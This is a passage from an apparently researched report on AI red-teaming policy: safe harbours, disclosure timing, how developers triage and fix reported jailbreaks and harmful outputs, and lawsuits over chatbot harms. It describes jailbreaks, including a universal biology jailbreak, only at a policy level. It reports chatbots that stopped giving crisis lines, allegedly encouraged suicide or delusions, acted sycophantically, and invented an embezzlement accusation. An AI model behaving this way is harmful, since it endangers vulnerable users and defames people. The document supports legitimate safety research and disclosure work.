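In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. The protection would cover research on any model behaviour, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. Most companies' existing safe harbours covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account.

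In the case of lawsuits, Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. The protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a person who sold a jailbreak or never reported it would not qualify. They consider it essential that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

Account suspensions are harder to handle, because the company must decide whether to block someone while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. The proposal offers two solutions. Universities and nonprofits could vet researchers, give them traceable API keys and answer for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. Vetting suits academics, but a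 freelance journalist or a teenager who is good at jailbreaks may have no institution to vouch for them, and would have to rely on appeals after losing access. API keys also don't give researchers access to the consumer chatbot. Gorijavolu and colleagues therefore want permission to test ordinary browser products at scale, with audit logs and rate limits to discourage abuse.

The promises also cover only claims by the developer, and no company can extend them to crimes. Knowingly generating some kinds of material, especially images, can be illegal in some places even for a researcher. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a follow-up policy memo by three of the same researchers (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), argued that companies were implicitly threatening to ban people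 who exposed safety flaws.

### What companies have promised since

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief Stanford HAI published in February 2025, notes that many developers pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. It found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI took a step towards it by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". A 2024 version of its bounty rules promised protection for "model issues research" that followed its policy, even though OpenAI would not normally pay for the results. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. It may also be unclear how this protection fits with later documents. Under the 2024 rules, the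 bounty policy prevailed over any inconsistent agreement, but OpenAI's 2026 consumer terms replace earlier agreements and ban bypassing safeguards outright. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a sentence to its current terms.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher made a good-faith effort, the arrangement Longpre and colleagues most wanted to end. The company kept that wording in its May 2026 bounty rules.

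The broadest promise comes from HackerOne, a bounty platform. In January 2026 it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that any company with a programme on the platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research, to exempt that research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis", and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance extends this protection to tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses, which ordinary security promises leave out. If the company and the researcher disagree about good faith, the guidance refers them to established best practice. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively.

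Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for security research is on by default in new programmes. Opting in doesn't add any products to a company's programme. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers only research on systems that the company owns or controls, and the researcher must report it while the programme is active. If the maker of the companion app adopted the statement, it could protect a researcher from legal action by that company but not by the developer of the model the app uses, so the researcher would need a promise from both.

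HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. Companies that adopt it display a badge on their programme page, so researchers can check for it before they start. The exemption from terms removes one reason for suspending an account, but it is weaker than the independent appeal in the 2024 proposal. OpenAI lets users appeal against a suspension, but the appeal goes to its own support team.

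### Telling the developer, and waiting

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw should normally tell the developer before telling the public. A private report takes little effort and gives the only party that can retrain the model a chance to do so. The lack of protection discourages this, because researchers who report a jailbreak under their own names admit to breaking the developer's terms, which they can avoid by posting it anonymously. A safe harbour would make reporting to the developer less risky than posting anonymously.

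Developers' rules give researchers limited guidance on how long to wait before publishing. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets no deadline, though the company says it wants only to coordinate timing. That policy and OpenAI's 2025 request that finders keep quiet while it works on a fix both cover only security flaws. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group quoted by Longpre and colleagues, argued that the customs of software security should "eventually apply" to misalignment.

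Ninety days may be the wrong time to wait before publishing a jailbreak of a language model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a researcher who broke Astra on launch day and waited 90 days would have published about two weeks after its successor arrived. The delay would have given some protection if the jailbreak still worked on GPT-6.2, but otherwise the warning would have reached people who relied on Astra too late. There may also be no complete fix to wait for.

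It makes more sense to publish the warning and the method on separate dates. Suppose a chatbot stops offering the crisis line in long conversations. Parents and deployers can act on that warning at once, and it barely helps an attacker. The researcher could publish it within days of telling the developer, with the number of conversations tested and the proportion that went wrong. A transcript could follow, with any methods of self-harm removed. For a universal jailbreak that gets answers about biological weapons, the researcher can say that it exists, which model it works on and how reliably, but should withhold the prompt and the answers even after 90 days, because a variation of the prompt might still work.

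Longpre and colleagues warn that overcautious researchers tend to share findings only with people they know, so others can't reproduce the work and the public learns about risks late. Researchers who withhold evidence from the public could still let somebody check their claims by giving all of it to an independent evaluator, or to other specialists who agree to protect it.

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several models should tell all of their developers. Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared vulnerability separately to each affected organisation and promises never to restrict such reports. The researcher should give every developer the same publication date, because publishing as soon as the first one has fixed the flaw would expose the others' customers. Deployers need a warning too, but an outsider rarely knows which products use a model. The developer has a list of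 its customers, so it should be responsible for warning them. Nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model, so the warning has to reach whoever runs them, which in practice may mean publishing it.

### Answering for copycats

If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak and a stranger uses it to hurt someone, critics say the researcher shares the blame for providing the means when misuse was easy to foresee. In Porter and colleagues' terms, the researcher may well be a cause of the harm. Causation alone isn't enough for blame, but the case for blame is stronger here because the researcher could usually have proved the point without publishing the prompt.

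The common defence that someone else would have found a jailbreak anyway is weaker the harder the jailbreak was to find. If the prompt is already circulating on a forum, publishing it in a paper adds little. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, by contrast, only four people got through all the questions. Most would-be copycats could not have done that themselves, so publishing such a jailbreak would give them a real advantage.

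The better reply is that staying silent about a fault also harms people. For example, if a fault led a model to give dangerous advice to 50 people a week, and press attention cut the developer's repair time from twelve weeks to two, publication would spare 500 people. These figures are invented, and there is little evidence that publicity speeds up repairs to models. OpenAI did withdraw its sycophantic update in April 2025 within days of users' complaints, but it already had an older version to go back to.

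When OpenAI reports flaws in other organisations' software, it accepts that publishing without the vendor's consent is sometimes justified. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets it go public if the vendor is unlikely to act or has not acted with appropriate diligence, or if disclosure is essential to protect people or the public interest. The policy is a poor guide to how much detail to publish about a jailbreak, because it covers software flaws, which vendors can often patch. But it is good evidence against the view that publishing without the developer's consent is always irresponsible.

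The charge is strongest against someone who releases a biology jailbreak without warning. It hardly applies to someone who describes the companion app's failure, because there the user is the victim and there is no attack to copy. Between these extremes, the researcher should answer for any help the publication gave attackers beyond what the warning required, and the developer for the time it left the flaw open after learning of it. If a researcher reported the companion app's fault in March, heard nothing and published in June, the developer could not blame the publication for harm to users in April and May.

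## How a reported flaw gets fixed or lost

Suppose the researcher who found the companion app's fault sends the developer a careful report in March. Before users are any safer, someone at the company has to read it, agree that the answers are harmful, decide how urgent the problem is, find a team to change the model or its filters, and check that the change worked. Someone should also tell the researcher what happened. The report can get lost at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to ignore it.

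### Sending the report to the right place

A researcher who finds a flaw must first choose where to report it. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and draws on consultations with 49 experts. Many researchers who look for such flaws did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and more than one of OpenAI's channels may cover the same problem. A report about self-harm can therefore reach security staff who are required by their rules to close it.

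The report may also lack details that the staff need. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through its website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the longest of the 12 forms has 53. A long form discourages people from reporting, but with a short one, the report on the companion app could end up naming only the model. The developer's staff may then test their own chatbot, see the crisis line appear as it should and close the case.

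Someone who reports a flaw and attaches child sexual abuse material as evidence may be distributing illegal images, but only one of the 12 channels gives guidance on such material.

When a flaw affects several developers, the one that receives the report doesn't normally pass it on, so the finder has to contact each of them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen otherwise. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* proposes a single form that can go to several developers at once. The finder wouldn't have to contact each developer separately, but each would still have to decide what to do with the report.

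### Deciding whether the output is harmful

The developer's staff decide whether a reported answer counts as harmful. They need software to help sort thousands of answers, and the choice of software can determine which ones count as harmful.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on two small Llama models from Meta and applied eight automated judges to the same answers. The attacks produced 2,080 answers. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers from one attack by hand and found 48 of them harmful, or about 5%. The attack success rates according to the automated judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

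The eight judges agreed only on the easy cases, rejecting 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of those 48, mostly replies to requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. It also flagged 45 answers that the researcher had passed, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs.

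Even with a single judge, the measured success rate depends on the cutoff. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if a rating of 3 or more counted as a successful attack, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. A triage team could drop more than two-thirds of its findings by raising the cutoff, without changing the model.

These percentages don't carry over to the leading developers, which have newer models, written policies and specialist graders. The prompts were all in English and came from one dataset, and Wan and colleagues treat their single labeller as a reference point, not as the truth. They also reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five of those papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, but the review left out most industry work. A large developer still has to choose categories and cutoffs. ChatGPT's classifiers have underrated dangerous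 content before, and a reported answer with too low a score would be easy to dismiss.

People find these judgements hard too. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Some described answers that began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Others weren't sure whether to count fictional bomb instructions that would not work. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset after disagreeing with their labels.

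Nineteen of the 22 studied single messages instead of conversations, so most of their tests could not have caught the companion app's failure. None had red teamed language models with experts from outside computer science, although one said only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

This is weak evidence about how the leading developers work. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, whereas OpenAI simulates long conversations with distressed users and consults physicians. The developers' reviewers are more likely to share the doubts about borderline answers, because those doubts come from the answers themselves. For example, a reviewer at OpenAI who reads a refusal followed by dangerous advice has to make the same choice as a student.

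### Ranking the flaw and finding an owner

Once staff agree that an answer is harmful, somebody ranks the flaw against others that need engineers' time, usually by how much harm it could do and how many people it affects. Somebody then has to take charge of the repair. Little research describes this stage from the inside.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. The participants came from technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. The study found that red teams often started work only after engineers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release.

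By then, a serious finding means redoing finished work and perhaps missing a launch date. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such findings "organizational resistance". One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The client's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

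Testers can also stop looking in the right places, a problem Ren and colleagues call inertia. Those who work alongside a model's developers learn how the developers think and tend to use attacks the developers expect. One manager told testers not to bother with methods already documented online because "the engineers would have fixed it already", which meant nobody would find out if the engineers hadn't.

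A third problem, which they call "mediocracy", arises when a company fixes only as much as it must to stay out of trouble. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant with safety rules, to avoid being the least. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A chatbot could encourage a user's despair for hours without using any word on such a list.

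The testers also had little standing to argue for their findings. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. If an intern's finding would delay a launch, a manager can lower its priority without having to explain why.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that subtle harms to vulnerable users often stay invisible until after release. This is plausible, but they have less evidence for it. Testers rarely drew on research about users, and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One tester described a survey in which older people who had received false information from AI weather alerts said they were unlikely to trust the technology again. Ren and colleagues did not interview users who had been harmed, so they can't show how many such harms earlier testing would have caught.

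The study also can't show how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google buries a finding, because the researchers found participants partly through other participants, more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, and official keyword lists are a feature of Chinese regulation. The e-commerce engineer thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could take security more seriously than companies trying to catch up. The leading Western developers also sometimes test early enough to change a model before launch, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2. But launch dates put pressure on testers everywhere, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update despite its own testers' unease.

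A finding can also get lost for the more ordinary reason that no one clearly owns it. A failure in long conversations about self-harm could be the responsibility of the people who train the model, those who run the classifiers or those who write the system prompt. Each team can reasonably believe that another is dealing with it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, including who is in charge of the repair, how they will check that it worked and how others can hold them to account.

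Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and two by Anthropic. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisations had no common standard for reporting what they found or what they improved afterwards, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a repair had dealt with the risk. The researchers warned that treating red teaming as the answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater".

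Reporting has improved since then, notably in OpenAI's system cards and its published response to the gpt-oss reviewers. Someone who finds a flaw still can't tell from a better average score whether anyone fixed it.

### Repairing the model and testing it again

Further training usually makes a bad answer less likely but not impossible, so whoever checks the fix has to measure how often the model still fails.

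For *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and scored them for harm. For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Some of that variation may come from the automated scoring. Even so, a tester who tried such a prompt only once after an attempted fix could get a harmless answer by chance and mark the flaw as fixed.

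Repeated testing helps, but rare failures take many tries to catch. If a model fails in one conversation in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If each conversation had 300 replies, a person or program would have to check 900,000 replies, and these would still cover only the kinds of conversation the tester had thought of.

The wording of the testers' instructions also changes the result. Michael Feffer, the first author of the 2024 critique, studied this with a different team, including Qian, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

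| Instructions to the attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gave examples of the harm | 21.7% |
| Gave no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined the harm explicitly | 15.1% |
| Gave no explicit definition | 18.7% |
| Named psychological harm in general | 20.7% |
| Named one type of psychological harm | 16.0% |
| Named one specific psychological harm | 22.7% |

More specific instructions did not make attacks more successful for every kind of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the most general instructions to 12.5% with the most specific, perhaps because naming something like ricin triggers refusals. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the model attacked (about 1.31).

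A developer that rewrites its red team's instructions between two rounds of testing could record an improvement when the model hasn't changed. Similarly, a red team that reports few psychological harms may have had unhelpful instructions.

The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than the others, because the five original instructions differed in other ways besides whether they included them. The attackers were programs, whereas a human tester might ignore a badly worded instruction or think of something better. The main patterns held when the team used an unnamed frontier model as attacker and then as target, though it resisted more attacks than the other models. One of the five sets of instructions came from Anthropic. The results are therefore a fair warning about the automated testing that leading developers do, but weaker evidence about their human red teams.

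A later version of a model can lose a fix that passed every test. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the code that language models write, found that some newer versions wrote less secure code than older ones, but could not determine why. It cites earlier evidence that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training more in some areas than in others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found Anthropic's Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, though a newer attacker model may explain part of the difference.

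Somebody has to keep the test for a reported flaw and run it on every later version of the model. OpenAI could do that with the prompts its DALL-E 3 testers found, because it had turned them into an automatic test. If a team closes a case in May and nobody is responsible for the test afterward, the flaw can return in the August model, and the company may not learn of it until another user reports it.

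### What the tester and the developer owe each other

Computer security has dealt with some of these problems by putting duties in writing. Before an exercise, a cyber red team and its host (the organisation whose systems it attacks) agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, limits and legal terms. Afterwards the red team must demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is, while the host must work with the red team on a repair and carry it out. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams and developers to adopt the same arrangement.

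Most of the duties transfer to language models, but several need changing because a repair can be partial or temporary.

| Duty in computer security | Who holds it | What changes for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and goals in writing | Both | Little, though the document should also list what nobody will test |
| Protect good-faith testers from legal action | Host | Nothing |
| Demonstrate the flaw and argue for its seriousness | Tester | The tester should report how many attempts failed out of how many, as well as the worst transcript |
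| Work on the repair and carry it out | Host | The host should state a target failure rate and test later versions against it |
| Tell the tester how the work is going | Host | Updates should continue after the first repair |
| Allow publication after a waiting period | Host | The flaw may never disappear completely, so the wait can't depend on a finished repair |

AI testers should pay more attention to their duty to argue for a flaw's seriousness. A transcript of one bad conversation is easy to dismiss as a fluke. A tester who reports that the model stopped giving the crisis line in 12 of 40 long conversations, and explains how that could harm a suicidal user, gives the person ranking the flaw evidence for judging its severity. The organization hosting the tests then owes the tester an equally specific answer.

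Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws have no known complete repair. They point out that security engineers have dealt with such flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence. This is good advice for jailbreaks, but it is harder to apply to the companion app, because making attacks harder doesn't help a user who isn't attacking anything.

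They also suggest that flaws with no complete fix may need a longer wait before disclosure. That is a reason to withhold the attack method for longer, but not to delay a warning.

Their position paper argues for the arrangement but doesn't test whether it gets more flaws fixed. Both lead authors work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. They know that tradition well and may be inclined to favour it. Still, written duties take little effort and would make it easier to see who had failed to act on a finding.

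The duty to keep the finder informed is probably the easiest to neglect, because users gain nothing from it directly. OpenAI's 2024 account of external red teaming has no step for it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that testers also follow up themselves. Following up is hard for someone who reported anonymously, though only three of the 12 channels in *FLARE-AI* allow anonymous reports.

A reply from the developer can also help reopen a report that staff closed by mistake. If the developer says it tested its own chatbot and found no problem, the researcher can explain that the failure occurred in the companion app, after 300 messages. Without a reply, the researcher can't tell whether the developer rejected the report, fixed the flaw or never read the email.

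### How long repairs take

Repair times for much ordinary software are public. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes security flaws to the companies responsible, gives them 120 days to repair each one and publishes the dates. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models are changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 of the Initiative's notices. For flaws that companies repaired, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For Google's Chrome browser, the median for outside reports was 44 days in 2025.

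These figures leave out unfixed flaws, which can be the majority when reports arrive in bulk. By November 2026, a programme called Patch the Planet had reported 2,118 flaws, of which 506 (24%) had been fixed.

Repair times for harmful outputs are much harder to find. None of the red-teaming studies described here gives a repair time or the share of reported outputs that a developer eventually fixed. Developers have published little about either. Google's one-in-six figure for its AI bounty gives no times and leaves out most harmful outputs, and OpenAI's quick return to the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 was a special case.

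A single repair date would mislead, since the flaw may only have become rarer. For each serious flaw, a developer could publish when it received the report, when it changed the model, how often the model failed before and after the change, and how often the next version fails. The maker of a companion app built on the model could then see, for example, that a flaw reported in March had appeared in 4% of long conversations, fell to 0.2% in May, and rose to 1% in the August model.

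## What courts have decided about harmful outputs

If a developer does not fix a dangerous flaw, people harmed by the flaw may sue. By early December 2026, developers and deployers had faced claims over suicides, a mass shooting, false accusations and a wrongly promised refund, but few of these cases had ended in a judgment.

How much an American ruling settles depends on when the judge makes it. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. At summary judgment, the judge reviews the evidence and decides whether the case needs a trial. A settlement ends the case without a decision on who was right.

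| Case | Harm | Legal theory | Main defence | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (Florida) | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Product liability, wrongful death | The app is not a product, and free-speech law protects it | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, then the parties settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI (California) | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Product liability, negligence | The user misused ChatGPT and broke its terms | Apparently no verdict |
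| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | False accusation of embezzlement | Defamation | OpenAI gave warnings and took care, and nobody believed the accusation | Summary judgment for OpenAI |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia) | Wrong advice about a refund | Negligent misrepresentation | The airline does not answer for its chatbot | The airline lost |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Danger to users, especially children | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data | OpenAI has strong protections for young users | Filed in October 2026 |

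### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, and that October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised Garcia's allegations in its ruling on the motions to dismiss. She alleged that Setzer became dependent on the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his worsening mental health. In his last conversation, a character urged him to come home to her, and he killed himself moments later. No court decided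 whether these allegations were true.

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a "product". Strict product liability applies to products and generally not to services or ideas. Judge Anne Conway rejected the second argument in part, writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The app therefore counted as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

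That distinction is easy to apply to an app's failure to check its users' ages, which is plainly a design choice, but harder to apply to the companion app's failure to keep mentioning the crisis line. That failure comes from how engineers trained and configured the model, but the user encounters it only as words. A plaintiff would call it a design defect and the company would call it expression. Conway's ruling leaves open which side would win.

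Conway also declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could raise the point again with more evidence. But she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

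Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app and had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it computing services. But Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' founders had built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Conway let her argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", a company that supplies part of another company's product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, lists the allegations supporting this argument.

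Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker helped integrate it and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only sells access to its model could therefore be liable if the model was already defective when the deployer received it, but it is harder to hold liable for a defect caused by integration than a developer whose engineers help build the deployer's app.

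In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and the families in four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court filings did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling is still useful to other plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts because it comes from one trial judge.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

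Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

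OpenAI answered in November 2025 that if Raine's death had any single cause, it was misuse or "unauthorized" use of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Raine had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

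The argument about terms has several weaknesses. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is easy to foresee that a teenager in despair will write to a chatbot about suicide, and a company that tests its answers to such messages has evidently foreseen it. California also lets minors cancel most contracts they sign. The parents are also suing partly for their own loss, and they never agreed to the terms on their son's behalf.

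OpenAI's other points are stronger. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's suicide, and a jury could decide that an illness, not the chatbot, caused the death. If ChatGPT referred the user to the crisis line 100 times, OpenAI can argue its safeguards mostly worked. The Raines can reply that OpenAI should have noticed the safeguards were not working for this user. A jury would need the complete conversations, rather than each side's preferred excerpts, to choose between these accounts.

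Other families have brought similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026, and that many of them now form a single coordinated proceeding. In October the group filed four more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). One judge can handle the questions that the coordinated cases share, so a ruling on the misuse defence could affect many families.

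The defence changes when the user hurts somebody else. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

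The outcome may depend largely on what the gunman typed. Someone who asks when a student building is busiest could be looking for a quiet place to study. If the gunman had described his plan, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that the danger was hidden.

### False statements in Georgia and Germany

In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT made up a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist doubted the answer, soon found that it was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

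In May 2025 a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment in Walters v. OpenAI for several independent reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the link and OpenAI told users that the model made mistakes. Walters also failed to identify any precaution that a careful company would have taken but OpenAI had not, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual losses.

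The court rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. If it were, no amount of care would protect a developer, since every model sometimes states falsehoods. A claimant therefore needs evidence of a specific failure, for example that the company ignored an earlier report of the same false accusation.

A German court reached a very different result in June 2026, ruling that Google is responsible for the AI summaries in its search results. A Hamburg court had taken a similar approach in September 2025, ordering xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

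Differences between German and American law explain part of the contrast. In Germany, the subject of a false statement can demand that the publisher stop repeating it, and doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. Germany also has no equivalent of the American rule that a public figure must show the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

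Chatbot users have also probably seen a warning about mistakes, whereas a search summary appears in answer to an ordinary search, and many people read nothing else. In either case, the warning goes to the reader, not the person accused. The warning helped OpenAI because the only known reader, a journalist, had doubted the answer. If the journalist had believed it and cancelled an interview with Walters, the warning would have been a weaker defence.

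### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page on the website, which explained that the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

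The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it seemed to make the chatbot a legal entity responsible for itself. In February 2024, the tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers don't have to check one page against another.

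The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, it failed to do so, and the customer lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling awarded a tiny sum, binds no other court, and doesn't establish whether the chatbot ran on a large language model. But its reasoning applies easily to companies that deploy language models. Under it, the maker of the companion app could not defend itself by saying that the model, not the company, had stopped giving the crisis line, or by pointing to a correct safety page elsewhere in the app. It might still blame the model's developer. The tribunal had no reason to consider that argument because nobody had sued whoever supplied Air Canada's chatbot.

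Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money, while the journalist in Walters didn't believe the answer he received and lost nothing. The outcomes differed more because of this than because of any disagreement about chatbots.

### Suits over OpenAI's safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share counsel, and long passages of the complaints are identical. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states give examples in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

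OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court had ruled on the accusations by early December. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so judges in nine states may have to consider many of the same questions and could decide them differently.

The states' cases target what OpenAI said, which avoids some of the problems that grieving families face. Such cases usually rest on consumer-protection laws, under which a state must show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people but often doesn't have to prove that a particular lie caused a particular injury. The states point to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and to an unfulfilled promise to give safety research more computing power. Penalties in such cases usually go to the state rather than to victims.

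A developer's own reports can hurt or help it here. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while its tests showed frequent failures in long conversations, the tests would be strong evidence of deception. If OpenAI had published those failures in a system card, it could say it had hidden nothing. But a parent choosing an app for a child is unlikely to read a system card, so disclosing the failures there may not make up for a careless claim in an app store.

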